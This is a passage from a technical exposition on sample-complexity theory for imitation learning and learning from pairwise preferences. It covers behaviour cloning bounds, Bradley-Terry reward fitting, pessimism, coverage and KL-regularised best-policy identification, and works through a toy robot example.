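Each step has an unknown weight vector w_h with d entries, whose length is at most a known number B. Behaviour cloning estimates the weights by maximum likelihood and mixes the resulting policy with a uniformly random one, giving the random policy weight A/(N^E + A). The mixing serves the same purpose as the imaginary recordings. The bound on the divergence is of order dH/N^E + AH/N^E, up to logarithmic factors, and the second term comes from the mixing. The bound for a finite MDP also has this term, but its other term, SAH/N^E, is always at least as large. In a linear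 MDP with more actions than features, the mixing term can be the larger one.

A greedy expert, which always picks the action with the highest linear score, would be a more obvious assumption, since every linear MDP has an optimal policy of this kind. But a slight change in the weights can completely change a greedy policy. If walking scores 1.50 and running 1.49, the greedy expert always walks, but a greedy policy with estimated weights that shift one score by 0.02 may always run. For a softmax policy, a small error in the weights changes each action probability by at most four times the length of that error, so accurate weights guarantee an accurate policy. Tiapkin and colleagues note that a 2021 paper by Rajaraman and others already showed how to get a near-optimal policy from an optimal greedy expert in this setting. That method does not reconstruct the expert's policy, which Tiapkin and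 colleagues need for the later stages.

Softmax experts can be close to optimal. If an agent maximises its return plus a bonus of weight α for acting randomly, its best policy in a linear MDP has exactly this form, with B = H√d/α. That policy is at most αH log A below the optimum. A small α makes the policy nearly greedy and B large, but the divergence bound depends on B only through a logarithm, so near-greedy softmax experts require few extra demonstrations. The stronger part of the assumption is that the features capture everything the expert's choices depend on. A skilled human driver who slows down for something the features omit is not a softmax expert in this sense.

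### From divergence to lost value

The learner ultimately needs a policy with high value. Because returns lie between 0 and H, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality gives

V_1^{π^E}(s_1) − V_1^{π^BC}(s_1) ≤ H √(KL_traj(π^E ‖ π^BC)/2)

A divergence of order SAH/N^E gives a loss of order √(SAH³/N^E). The clone can fall short of the optimum by this amount plus ε_E, the expert's own shortfall. Tiapkin and colleagues call the result a bit counter-intuitive, because one would expect learning from an expert to be faster, but a learner that plays N^E episodes itself and observes rewards achieves a similar rate.

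A finer inequality from the same paper separates two cases:

V_1^{π^E}(s_1) − V_1^{π^BC}(s_1) ≤ √(4v KL_traj(π^E ‖ π^BC)) + 5H KL_traj(π^E ‖ π^BC)

v = E_{π^E} [ Σ_h Var_{a ~ π_h^E} Q_h^{π^BC}(s_h, a) ]

Here v measures how much value varies among the actions the expert randomises between, if the clone plays the rest of the episode. A deterministic expert takes only one action in each state, so every variance in the sum is zero and the square-root term vanishes, leaving a loss of order SAH²/N^E.

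The robot example illustrates both rates. At the first step, walking is worth 1.5 and running 1.4. If the expert walks with probability 0.8, 100 demonstrations leave a typical error of 0.04 in the estimate of that probability, and a clone that walks too rarely by this amount loses 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.004. If the expert always walks, all 100 demonstrations are identical, and the smoothed clone runs with probability 1/102 and loses about 0.001. With 10,000 demonstrations, the loss falls by a factor of 10 for the random expert's clone, to about 0.0004, and by a factor of 100 for the deterministic expert's clone, to about 0.00001.

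### Averages, and experts that are optimal

The clone of the random expert is as likely to walk slightly too often as slightly too rarely, and when it walks too often it does better than the expert. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues proved a faster rate in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) by allowing such errors to cancel. In states that appear in the demonstrations, their clone chooses each action as often as the expert did there, and in all other states it acts uniformly at random. Its loss, averaged over possible sets of demonstrations, is at most of order SH² log(N^E)/N^E, even for a stochastic expert.

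This average does not provide the guarantee that best-policy identification requires, because a single learner has only one set of demonstrations and its errors need not cancel. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that for every learner and any number of demonstrations, there is an environment with three states and two actions, and a stochastic expert, for which the loss is at least of order H/√N^E with probability at least 1/8. This holds even if the learner can consult the expert while it acts.

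For deterministic experts, the fast rate does hold with high probability, and Rajaraman and colleagues derive it without using KL divergence. Their clone copies the expert exactly in every recorded state, so it can make mistakes only in unrecorded ones. If the expert reaches a state with probability w at some step, all N^E demonstrations miss it at that step with probability (1 − w)^{N^E}. On average, that state therefore adds w(1 − w)^{N^E}, which is always below 1/N^E, to the chance of meeting an unrecorded state. With S states and H steps, the average chance of meeting an unrecorded state during an episode is at most SH/N^E. A mistake there reduces the total reward by at most H, so the average loss is at most SH²/N^E.

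They also prove a matching lower bound of order SH²/N^E. In a state that no demonstration visits, the learner has no data on the expert's action or on where its own actions lead, and in the hard environment a wrong action reduces reward for the rest of the episode. The bound of Tiapkin and colleagues for deterministic experts has an extra factor of A because their cloned policy gives every untried action some probability, even in states where the expert's action is known. If the only goal were to imitate a deterministic expert, the learner would do better without this smoothing.

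An optimal expert can also be random. If running caused a fall with probability 0.5 instead of 0.6, walking and running would both be worth 1.5 at the first step, and an expert could mix them in any proportion without losing value. A clone that had seen only one of the two actions could play it every time and still be optimal. Tiapkin and colleagues use this to explain why the method of Rajaraman and colleagues does well with optimal experts, because the method only has to find part of the support, meaning some of the actions that the expert takes with positive probability. Estimating the proportions would take more data without increasing the value.

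Knowing the transitions would also help. Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm for this case that copies the expert in the states recorded in half of the demonstrations. In other states, it chooses actions so that its visit frequencies match those in the other half. For a deterministic expert, the loss falls to the smaller of SH^(3/2)/N^E and H√(S/N^E), up to constants, so knowing the transitions reduces the loss by at least a factor of √H. Practice episodes could therefore improve imitation itself, but the algorithm of Tiapkin and colleagues doesn't use them this way because it fixes the clone before practice begins.

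### Long episodes

The rates for deterministic experts in finite MDPs contain H². People often attribute this to compounding errors: one mistake takes the clone into states that the expert never visited, where it makes more mistakes. Foster and colleagues show that this explanation is incomplete. They consider a class of K candidate policies that includes the expert, and returns between 0 and R. For a deterministic expert, behaviour cloning satisfies

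V_1^{π^E}(s_1) − V_1^{π^BC}(s_1) ≤ 8R log(2K/δ) / N^E

with probability at least 1 − δ. The horizon does not appear, but it can enter through R and K. If every step has a reward of up to 1, then R = H. If the policy may be different at every step, a finite MDP has A^(SH) deterministic policies, and log K = HS log A. Together these give H². If the expert follows the same rule at every step, log K is only S log A and the loss grows linearly with H. If in addition the return is at most 1, as when the only reward is for success at the end, the bound does not grow with H at all.

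The proof avoids compounding by counting episodes instead of steps. The probability that the expert and the clone choose different actions at some point in an episode is the same whichever of them is in control, because they produce the same trajectories until they first disagree. If they never disagree, the return is the same, and if they do, the loss is at most R, so the expected loss is at most R times the probability of a disagreement.

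For stochastic experts, the bound becomes

√(σ² log(K/δ)/N^E) + R log(N^E) log(K/δ)/N^E

up to constants. Here σ² plays the same role as v above, but uses the value of an action when the expert, not the clone, plays the rest of the episode. This makes it more useful for optimal experts. All the actions that an optimal expert mixes have the same value, so σ² is zero and the fast rate holds with high probability even though the expert is random. The slow rate therefore comes from randomising between better and worse actions. In general σ² can be as large as R². If no single action changes the expected return by more than a fixed amount, σ² grows only in proportion to H.

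| Expert | Result | Order of the lost value | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Rajaraman and colleagues | SH²/N^E | High probability |
| Deterministic | Tiapkin and colleagues | SAH²/N^E | High probability |
| Deterministic, one of K policies | Foster and colleagues | R log K/N^E | High probability |
| Stochastic | Rajaraman and colleagues | SH² log(N^E)/N^E | Average over sets of demonstrations |
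| Stochastic | Tiapkin and colleagues | √(SAH³/N^E) | High probability |
| Stochastic, one of K policies | Foster and colleagues | √(σ² log K/N^E) + R log(N^E) log K/N^E | High probability |

Foster and colleagues also trained neural networks to imitate experts over episodes of different lengths, with rewards scaled so that longer episodes did not give more total reward. For a simulated walking figure and the Atari game BeamRider, the loss did not grow noticeably with episode length. It did grow in a task that required closing a sequence of open brackets in the right order, where the expert network became more complex as the sequences got longer. This corresponds to a larger K in the theory.

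### Tasks with many correct answers

A mathematics problem may have millions of correct solutions that differ in method or wording. An expert's preference among them is hard to model and doesn't affect the reward. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study this problem with one step per episode: the state is a question, the action is a whole answer, and the reward is 1 if the answer is correct. They assume the true reward is one of M known candidates and let the expert choose among correct answers in any way.

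Maximum likelihood can fail completely under this assumption. Suppose every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and there are two candidate rewards. Under the true reward only 0 is ever correct, and under the other both answers always are. Every demonstration then shows the answer 0, which is consistent with both rewards. A policy that answers 0 on the demonstrated questions and 1 on all others is optimal for the second reward and fits the demonstrations perfectly. Maximum likelihood over all policies that are optimal for either reward may therefore choose it, and if nearly all test questions are new, its accuracy is close to zero. This doesn't contradict the bounds for finite MDPs, because the number of questions here is unlimited and no number of demonstrations is large compared with it.

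Maximum likelihood can fail even with a single question and unlimited data when each candidate reward is allowed only one policy, the one that picks uniformly among the answers that reward accepts. Suppose the true reward accepts 11 answers, a false one accepts 10, and they have one answer in common, which the expert always gives. The policy for the false reward gives that answer with probability 1/10 and the policy for the true reward with probability 1/11, so maximum likelihood picks the false reward, and the cloned policy is right only 10% of the time. With larger sets of answers, its accuracy can be arbitrarily close to zero.

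Joshi and colleagues give a different learner whose error is of order log M/N^E when the expert is always correct, however many correct answers there are. It goes through the demonstrations once, answering each question before it sees the expert's answer. It makes at most about log M mistakes in total, without being told which of its answers were wrong. When the expert is optimal, their assumption is also weaker than the usual one. They show that any class of K candidate experts can be turned into at most K candidate rewards, each of which accepts exactly the answers that one of those experts might give. A learner that does well on these rewards also does well on the true one.

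Such a learner could not simply replace behaviour cloning in the procedure of Tiapkin and colleagues, because it may never give some of the expert's correct answers, which would make the divergence of the expert from the learned policy infinite. Comparisons could also help in the case with two answers, where maximum likelihood failed. An annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model chooses 0 more often than 1 if only 0 is correct, and chooses each equally often if both are, so the learner could identify the true reward from enough comparisons.

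## What pairwise comparisons reveal about the reward

Demonstrations do not show how much the expert's actions are worth. To find out, the learner must turn the annotator's N^RM answers into rewards whose sum over an episode it can maximise.

### Fitting a reward by maximum likelihood

Let o^k be 1 if the annotator preferred τ1 to τ0 in pair k, and 0 otherwise. From a class of candidate rewards, *Demonstration-Regularized RL* picks the one that makes the recorded answers most likely:

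r̂ = argmax_r Σ_k [ o^k log σ(r(τ1^k) − r(τ0^k)) + (1 − o^k) log(1 − σ(r(τ1^k) − r(τ0^k))) ]

In a finite MDP, a candidate reward is a list of SAH numbers between 0 and 1, one for each step, state and action. In a linear MDP, it is a list of dH weights. The difference between two returns is linear in these unknowns, so with a sigmoid link, fitting the reward is an ordinary logistic regression, which standard software can solve.

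The accuracy of the fit is easiest to bound when there are only K candidate rewards. Suppose a wrong candidate's predicted answer probabilities have mean squared error e over pairs from the sampling policy. This candidate fits the answers at least as well as the true reward with probability at most exp(−N^RM e/2). The probability of selecting any candidate with error e or more is therefore at most K exp(−N^RM e/2), which equals δ when e = 2 log(K/δ)/N^RM. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the root-mean-square error of the selected candidate's predicted probabilities is at most about 0.045, with probability at least 95%.

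For an infinite class, the proof covers the candidates with a finite number of narrow bands. The logarithm of that number is roughly the number of unknowns, SAH or dH, times a logarithmic factor. Write dim for the number of unknowns. An error of x in a probability corresponds to an error of at most ζx in the difference in returns, because the slope of σ is at least 1/ζ. With probability at least 1 − δ, this gives

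E[ ( [r*(τ1) − r*(τ0)] − [r̂(τ1) − r̂(τ0)] )² ] ≤ ζ² (dim + log(1/δ)) / N^RM

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here r* is the true reward, and the expectation is over pairs of trajectories drawn from the sampling policy.

The InstructGPT team split its annotators' rankings into pairs. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) study this splitting under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. The reward estimated from the pairs still converges to the true reward, although pairs from the same ranking are not independent. Maximising the likelihood of the whole ranking gives an estimate with smaller variance when there is a lot of data.

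### Unknown shift, known scale

The answers depend only on differences in return, so the learner can't detect a constant added to every return. Such a constant doesn't affect which policy is best, because it changes the value of every policy equally. The learner also can't fully determine how a return is divided among the steps. For example, raising all first-step rewards by 0.1 and lowering all second-step rewards by 0.1 leaves every return unchanged.

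The scale of the reward matters, and the learner can recover it only because annotators are inconsistent. Suppose the robot's annotator always picked the trajectory with the higher return. If walking were worth 0.45 per step, the best policy would be to walk and then run, with value 1.45 against 1.4 for always running. If walking were worth 0.3, walking and then running would return only 1.3, so always running would be better. Yet both rewards rank all possible trajectories in the same order, so the annotator would give identical answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the annotator prefers a lucky double run to walking and then running 63% of the time if walking is worth 0.45 and 67% of the time if it is worth 0.3, so the learner can distinguish the two rewards with enough comparisons.

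In their paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove that comparison data may not determine the optimal policy if the link function has no minimum slope, or if the learner does not know which of two link functions applies.

### The cost of a flat link function

For the Bradley-Terry model, ζ grows like e^H. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it takes ζ² × SAH comparisons to bring the bound on the mean squared error down to 1. In a finite MDP with 10 states and 4 actions, that is about 4.5 million comparisons at H = 5, where ζ is about 150, and about 190 billion at H = 10.

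The bound is pessimistic for this link function because the answers are nearly certain, and so less noisy, where the sigmoid is flat. The slope of the sigmoid at any point equals the variance of the answer there. The proof by Tiapkin and colleagues uses the Hellinger distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions that accounts for this variance. Converting that distance directly into a difference in returns replaces ζ² with ζ, the same power that appears in their condition on N^RM. The two figures above then fall to about 30,000 and 9 million.

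The growth is still exponential in H. In 100,000 comparisons, the annotator picks the worse trajectory about 12 times if the returns differ by 9 and about 5 times if they differ by 10. Only those few answers help distinguish a difference of 9 from a difference of 10. Tiapkin and colleagues note that no method can avoid the exponential dependence for every distribution of trajectories.

Many problems are easier than this. ζ depends on the range of the return, not the number of steps. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end, the same formula gives ζ of about 5 for an episode of any length. Also, ζ describes the pair of trajectories whose returns differ as much as possible. If a competent policy produces both trajectories, their returns may be close, and the sigmoid is steepest when the difference is near zero.

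### Accurate on the data, wrong for the chosen policy

The error bound is an average over trajectories from the sampling policy, but the learner will use the reward to evaluate other policies. Suppose the robot can also jump at the first step. Jumping has a true reward of 0 and leaves the robot upright. Suppose also that the learner already knows the transitions and the rewards for walking and running, so only the reward for jumping is unknown. The sampling policy walks and then runs, except that it jumps at the first step with probability 0.001.

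There is a 37% chance that exactly one of the 1,000 trajectories in 500 pairs contains a jump. That trajectory returns 1 and its partner 1.5, so the annotator prefers the jump with probability σ(−0.5), about 0.38. If the annotator does prefer it, maximum likelihood sets the reward for jumping to 1, the largest value allowed, because any increase makes that answer more likely. The learner's estimated return for jumping and running is then 2, so it selects that policy, whose true value of 1 is 0.5 below the optimum.

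The estimated reward is very accurate by the measure in the bound. Only about 0.2% of pairs from the sampling policy contain a jump, and the error on those pairs is 1, so the mean squared error is about 0.002. But the learner looks for the policy with the highest estimated value, so it favors policies that go where the estimated reward is much too high.

More comparisons would correct this mistake, since 50,000 pairs contain about 100 jumps. But for any fixed number of comparisons, an action can be rare enough to cause the same mistake. For every number of comparisons above one, Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with one state and four actions in which the policy that maximizes the maximum-likelihood reward loses at least 0.1 on average. They connect this failure to a 2022 observation by Gao and others that as a policy is trained against a learned reward, its true reward first rises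 and then falls.

A reward estimate with a small mean squared error can still misjudge a policy that the sampling policy covers poorly. Let C be the largest ratio, over all trajectories, of a trajectory's probability under the policy of interest to its probability under the sampling policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the error in the estimated advantage of that policy over the sampling policy is at most √(C × mean squared error). For jumping and then running, C is 1,000 and the bound is √(1,000 × 0.002), or about 1.4, while the actual error is 1. For walking and then running, C is almost exactly 1 and the bound is about 0.045.

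### Pessimism

In this example the data cover the optimal policy well, and the learner goes wrong only by overrating a policy that the data cover poorly. The standard remedy is to judge each policy by the worst reward consistent with the data. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) does this for general classes of rewards. Its learner is offline, so it has a fixed dataset and cannot act in the environment.

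The method first collects all candidate rewards whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the maximum. Let G(π; r) be the value of policy π minus the value of a reference policy, both under reward r. The learner returns the policy π̂ that maximizes the smallest G(π; r) over these rewards. The method needs a reference policy because comparisons determine only differences in return, so a single policy's value could be uncertain by any constant.

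After one answer in favour of jumping, the reward for jumping could still be 0. Jumping and then running could therefore return as little as 1, whereas walking and then running is certain to return 1.5, so the pessimistic learner correctly chooses to walk and then run.

The guarantee follows from two inequalities. If the true reward r* is in the set, then for any policy π

G(π̂; r*) ≥ min_r G(π̂; r) ≥ min_r G(π; r)

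The loss from playing π̂ in place of π is therefore at most G(π; r*) − G(π; r'), where r' is the worst reward in the set for π. Both rewards fit the data, so G(π; r*) and G(π; r') are close if the data cover π. The bound does not depend on how well the data cover π̂. When the reference is the sampling policy and the transitions are known, Zhan and colleagues bound the loss relative to π by order ζ√(C × dim/N^RM), up to logarithmic factors. The returned policy is also at least as good as the sampling policy whenever the true reward is in the set. If the learner must estimate the transitions from the same dataset, the bound has a second term that depends on how well the data cover individual steps.

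When the reward is linear in known features, Zhu and colleagues compute a policy's worst-case value by subtracting from its estimated value a penalty proportional to the uncertainty in the direction of its average features. They show that the resulting rate, √(d/N^RM) times a measure of coverage, is the best possible up to constants when the bound on the rewards is fixed.

For general reward classes, finding the policy with the best worst-case value over a set of rewards is computationally hard. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the set with a penalty term in practice. *Toward Conservative Planning from Preferences in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a tractable algorithm that learns a model of the environment and improves on any chosen reference policy. A penalty for moving away from the original policy, as in InstructGPT, can also act as a form of pessimism, and Tiapkin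 and colleagues use such a penalty instead of a set of rewards.

### Covering trajectories or covering steps

Whole trajectories are much harder to cover than single steps. Suppose the policy of interest always takes the same action, and the sampling policy chooses between that action and one other with equal probability. The policy of interest is then 2 times as likely as the sampling policy to take that action at any one step, but 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely to take it 10 steps in a row. In ordinary offline learning, where the data include a reward for every step, coverage of each step is usually enough.

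Zhan and colleagues prove that bounding the coverage ratio at every step is not always enough to learn from comparisons. For any bound C greater than 1, there are problems in which any learner loses at least order min(C − 1, 1), no matter how many comparisons it has, even if the return is a sum of per-step rewards. When C bounds the ratio for whole trajectories, the loss can shrink with more data, but for large datasets it is still at least of order √((C − 1)/N^RM).

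Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, give a later and more favourable result, an algorithm for comparisons whose loss is of order H²√(C/N^RM), where C is only the per-step ratio. The bound also contains constants that depend on the comparison model and the range of returns, so it does not remove the difficulty with ζ. The result requires the return to be a sum of per-step rewards. It also requires that a single policy, which depends only on the current state and step, produced both trajectories in every pair, whereas Zhan and colleagues allow the two trajectories to come from any two distributions.

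A two-step problem with actions x and y shows why the source of the data matters. Suppose half of the recorded trajectories are x then y, and the other half are y then x. Each action appears half the time at each step, so the per-step ratio is 2 for every policy. Every recorded return is 1 whether x is worth 1 and y is worth 0 at both steps, or the reverse. The learner therefore can't determine from any number of comparisons whether to choose x twice or y twice. A policy that chose independently at each step would also produce trajectories with x twice and y twice, and comparing those would show which is better.

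When actions at different steps are independent, the variance of the error in the return is the sum of the variances at each step, so errors at different steps cannot cancel in the variance. A cloned policy chooses its actions using only the current state and step, as Ren and Xie require. A dataset pooled from several policies may not meet this condition, because earlier actions give information about which policy is acting and therefore about its later choices.

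Even under these conditions, learning from feedback on whole trajectories takes more trajectories than learning from feedback on each step. Ren and Xie prove that when each trajectory comes with a noisy score for its total return, learning takes order H⁴/ε² trajectories if coverage is good. The known lower bound with per-step rewards is of order H³/ε². Their hard example has one state per step, two actions and deterministic transitions, so the extra factor of H comes entirely from combining H rewards into one number.

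It is also essential that a trajectory's reward is the sum of its per-step rewards. Suppose instead that an episode succeeds only if every step does, as in a proof, where one false step invalidates the result. Ren and Xie show that a learner may then need order 2^H scored trajectories, or about a million at H = 20, even when the per-step ratio is at most 2.

### Turning preferences into rewards during learning

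All these difficulties come from fitting the reward to data collected in advance. A learner that can ask for comparisons while it acts can instead ask about the trajectories it actually reaches. Wang and colleagues use this to run existing reward-based algorithms on preferences. Their method fixes one trajectory τ0 and keeps a set of rewards that agree with the answers so far. Whenever the reinforcement learning algorithm asks for a reward, the method does the following:

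1. If all the rewards in the set nearly agree on the difference between the new trajectory and τ0, it returns that difference without asking anyone.
2. Otherwise it asks for the same comparison many times, averages the answers, and inverts the link function to obtain an estimate of the difference.
3. It returns this estimate and removes the rewards that no longer fit.

The reinforcement learning algorithm needs exactly as many episodes as it would with observed rewards. In a finite MDP, it needs on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes and ζ²H²S²A²/ε² comparisons. Wang and colleagues conclude that preference feedback requires few or no extra episodes. However, it can require many human answers, because the number of comparisons is the number of episodes multiplied by SAζ²/H, a factor that is usually far greater than one.

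These figures also apply to a different kind of question, in which the annotator compares two single state-action pairs by their immediate reward, so that a standard algorithm can receive a reward at each step. For comparisons of whole trajectories, the method needs an algorithm that can learn from one reward per episode, which changes the bounds.

The reduction makes several other assumptions. The learner must know the link function, which must have a minimum slope, and the true reward must belong to the candidate class. The reinforcement learning algorithm must tolerate small errors in its rewards, although most algorithms for finite MDPs do. Answers to repeated questions must also be independent. A single person is likely to remember the previous answer, so in practice the repetitions would have to go to different people. If those people have different rewards, averaging their answers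 no longer estimates one reward.

Wang and colleagues also consider learning the whole reward before training starts. They argue that without good existing data, the learner would first have to explore the environment, which is at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself. Demonstrations can provide this data. A policy cloned from a good expert already produces the trajectories that matter most, so a single batch of comparisons can be useful without a separate exploration phase.

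### Raters who depart from the model

Real preferences may not fit any reward. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky found in experiments that people can prefer one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. For such preferences, Wang and colleagues look for a policy that the annotator prefers to any other policy at least half the time. Such a policy always exists if it may randomise. When preferences depend only on the final state of a finite MDP, finding one to within ε takes order H³S²A/ε² episodes and as many comparisons.

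Raters can also judge consistently by the wrong reward. Suppose the robot's annotators find walking dull and treat each step of it as worth 0.3 instead of 0.5. More comparisons bring the estimate closer to 0.3, and the learner becomes more confident that it should always run, a policy worth 1.4 when 1.5 is possible. The answers fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so the learner cannot detect the mistake from them.

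Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, calculate how much harm such deviations can do. In each of T episodes, their learner compares its trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy and receives an answer from each of M raters. Each rater's answer probabilities may differ from the ideal ones by at most ω in total over all episodes. The learner's regret is the gap between the best possible chance of beating the reference policy and its own chance, summed over episodes. For any learner, there is a problem in which the regret is at least of order max(√(T/M), ω), up to logarithmic factors and with this bound capped at T.

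A small bias in the robot's annotators would use up a large budget. When they compare an episode of walking and then running with one that starts with a run, their answer probabilities are off by just under 0.05, which adds up to about 470 over 10,000 such comparisons. Going from one rater to 100 would lower √(T/M) from 100 to 10, but that is the smaller part of the bound. Extra raters do not reduce ω because the model allows all of them to be wrong in the same direction.

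Shi and colleagues give an algorithm with regret of order √(T/M) + ω, up to logarithmic factors. It gives less weight to comparisons it is still uncertain about, so that a biased answer there cannot distort the whole estimate. A learner that treats every answer as unbiased can have regret of order min(ω√T, T). With T = 10,000, ω = 50 and M = 4, this is 5,000, compared with about 100 for the weighted method, ignoring constants.

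These results concern regret, so they do not directly give the number of comparisons needed for best-policy identification. They do show that the average loss per episode can still go to zero if the total deviation ω grows more slowly than the number of episodes T. But if each answer is off by a fixed amount, as with the annotators who dislike walking, ω grows in proportion to T, and no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss goes to zero.

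## Why a penalty for leaving a reference policy speeds up identification

After fitting a reward to the comparisons, the learner could run an ordinary BPI algorithm on that estimate, which takes about H³SA/ε² episodes in a finite MDP. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* instead adds to the objective a penalty for leaving a fixed reference policy. The number of episodes then grows like 1/ε rather than 1/ε², although the proved bound grows faster with S and H.

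### The regularised value and its best policy

Write π̃ for the reference policy and λ > 0 for the strength of the penalty. The regularised value of a policy π is

V_{λ,1}^π(s_1) = V_1^π(s_1) − λ KL_traj(π ‖ π̃)

Because the penalty is a sum over steps, the regularised value has Bellman equations of its own:

Q_{λ,h}^π(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + Σ_s' p_h(s' | s, a) V_{λ,h+1}^π(s')

V_{λ,h}^π(s) = Σ_a π_h(a | s) Q_{λ,h}^π(s, a) − λ KL(π_h(s) ‖ π̃_h(s))

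with V_{λ,H+1}^π = 0. The penalty for the current step appears only in V, because it depends on the whole distribution over actions and not on the single action taken.

To find the best policy, work backwards from the last step. Suppose the learner will act optimally from step h+1 onwards, which fixes a number Q(a) for each action in the current state. It now has to choose the distribution π that maximises Σ_a π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(π ‖ π̃). The answer is

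π*(a) = π̃(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Σ_b π̃(b) exp(Q(b)/λ)

To check this, let F = λ log Σ_b π̃(b) exp(Q(b)/λ). The formula then rearranges to Q(a) = F + λ log(π*(a)/π̃(a)), and substituting this into the objective gives

Σ_a π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(π ‖ π̃) = F − λ KL(π ‖ π*)

The divergence on the right is positive unless π = π*. So π* is the only maximiser, F is the optimal value of the state, and any other policy achieves less than F by exactly λ times its divergence from π*.

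For example, suppose the reference takes two actions with probabilities (0.9, 0.1), and their Q values are (0, 1). With λ = 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27, so the best policy is about (0.77, 0.23). With λ = 0.1, the second weight is 0.1 × e^10 ≈ 2,200, and the second action gets more than 99.9% of the probability. Always taking the second action incurs a penalty of λ log 10, or about 2.3λ. This exceeds the action's Q value of 1 when λ = 1, but is only 0.23 when λ = 0.1. An action that the reference never takes has zero weight for every λ, whatever its Q value.

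Regularised BPI is the problem of identifying a good policy for this value. The (ε, δ)-PAC condition is the same as before, except that it compares the returned policy's regularised value with the highest possible one, V_{λ,1}*(s_1), and the bound on the stopping time may depend on λ. A policy can meet this condition and still do poorly on the original reward. In the example with λ = 1, the best regularised policy earns 0.23 on average, although 1 is possible.

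### Why errors cost their square

The penalty makes the objective strongly concave, meaning that it has one peak and falls away from it at least as fast as a parabola. A small error in Q moves the learner's policy a short distance from the peak, where the objective is nearly flat. If the estimated Q values in a state are each off by at most e, the policy computed from them loses at most e²/(2λ) in that state.

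In the earlier example with λ = 1, a learner that estimates the second Q value as 1.1 instead of 1 takes the second action with probability 0.250 instead of 0.232. Its loss is the divergence between these two policies, which is about 0.0009, below the general bound of 0.005. If the error falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the loss falls by a factor of about 100. Without the penalty, the learner would pick the action with the higher estimate. When two actions are nearly tied, an error of e can then make it pick the wrong one and lose an amount of order e.

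After n observations, the error in Q is typically of order 1/√n, so the loss is of order 1/√n without the penalty and 1/(λn) with it. Ignoring the dependence on S, A and H, reaching a loss of ε takes about 1/ε² observations without the penalty and 1/(λε) with it. For λ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the penalty reduces the number of observations from about 10,000 to about 100.

The same comparison explains why no learner can do better. Suppose the reference takes each of two actions half the time, and one action is better by g, but the learner doesn't know which. Its safest choice is to take each half the time. A calculation in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) implies that the learner then loses λ log cosh(g/(2λ)), which is about g²/(8λ) when g is small compared with λ and about g/2 when g is large. With λ = 1, a gap of 0.01 causes a loss of only about 0.00001,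 and the gap must reach 0.28 before the loss is 0.01. The learner can ignore smaller gaps, and larger ones take few observations to detect. If λ is much smaller than ε, the gaps that matter are large compared with λ, and the problem is as hard as it was without the penalty.

### How UCBVI-Ent+ explores and stops

UCBVI-Ent+ is an algorithm for regularised BPI in finite MDPs. UCBVI stands for upper confidence bound value iteration, which plans as if uncertain actions were as good as the data permit. Before each episode, the learner goes through these steps:

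1. It computes an upper bound Q̄ and a lower bound Q̲ on the optimal regularised Q values, working backwards from the last step.
2. It computes the optimistic policy π̄, which is the best regularised policy for Q̄.
3. It computes a bound G on how far π̄ is from optimal. If G is at most ε at the starting state, it stops and returns π̄.
4. Otherwise it draws a number h' uniformly from 0, 1, ..., H and plays one episode with π̄, except that at step h' it takes the action for which Q̄ − Q̲ is largest. If h' = 0, it follows π̄ throughout.

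The upper bound comes from

Q̄_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + Σ_s' p̂_h(s' | s, a) V̄_{h+1}(s') + b_h(s, a)

which the learner limits to the range from 0 to H. Here p̂ is the observed frequency of each transition, and V̄ is F computed from Q̄. If the learner has tried the action n times in that state and step, the bonus b is H√(2ℓ(n)/n), with ℓ(n) = log(2SAH/δ) + S log(e(1 + n)). Subtracting the bonus instead of adding it gives Q̲. The planning step takes the reward as a given function, so the learner can use the reward estimated from comparisons in the same way.

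The random step h' makes the learner try actions that the optimistic policy π̄ rarely takes. The bound e²/(2λ) requires an accurate Q value for every action in a state. If π̄ takes some action once in a thousand visits, following π̄ alone would leave that action's value uncertain for a long time. The learner therefore follows π̄ except at step h', where it takes the action whose value is least certain. Because it reaches that step exactly as π̄ would, it tests these actions in the states that π̄ visits. In the two-step robot example, h' is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. When h' = 1, the robot starts with whichever of walking and running has the wider interval.

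The bound on the gap is again a recursion:

W_h(s, a) = (1 + 1/H) Σ_s' p̂_h(s' | s, a) G_{h+1}(s') + min{H, 5H² ℓ(n)/n}

G_h(s) = min{ H, Σ_a π̄_h(a | s) W_h(s, a) + (1/(2λ)) max_a (Q̄_h(s, a) − Q̲_h(s, a))² }

BPI-UCBVI has no penalty, and each step of its recursion adds a term that shrinks like 1/√n, while both new terms here shrink like 1/n. For example, with λ = 1, an interval of width 0.2 adds 0.02 to the bound, and an interval of width 0.1 adds 0.005.

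As with BPI-UCBVI, the sample complexity follows from adding up G over the episodes before the learner stops, which gives more than ε(ι − 1). For an upper limit on the sum, note that the width Q̄ − Q̲ accumulates bonuses of order H/√n over up to H steps. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its square is at most of order H³ times the sum of 1/n along the episode. Another factor of about H comes from testing one random step at a time. Finally, for each of the HSA combinations of step, state and action, adding 1/n over successive visits gives only a logarithm. The total is of order H⁵SA/λ, multiplied by ℓ and a logarithm, and dividing by ε gives

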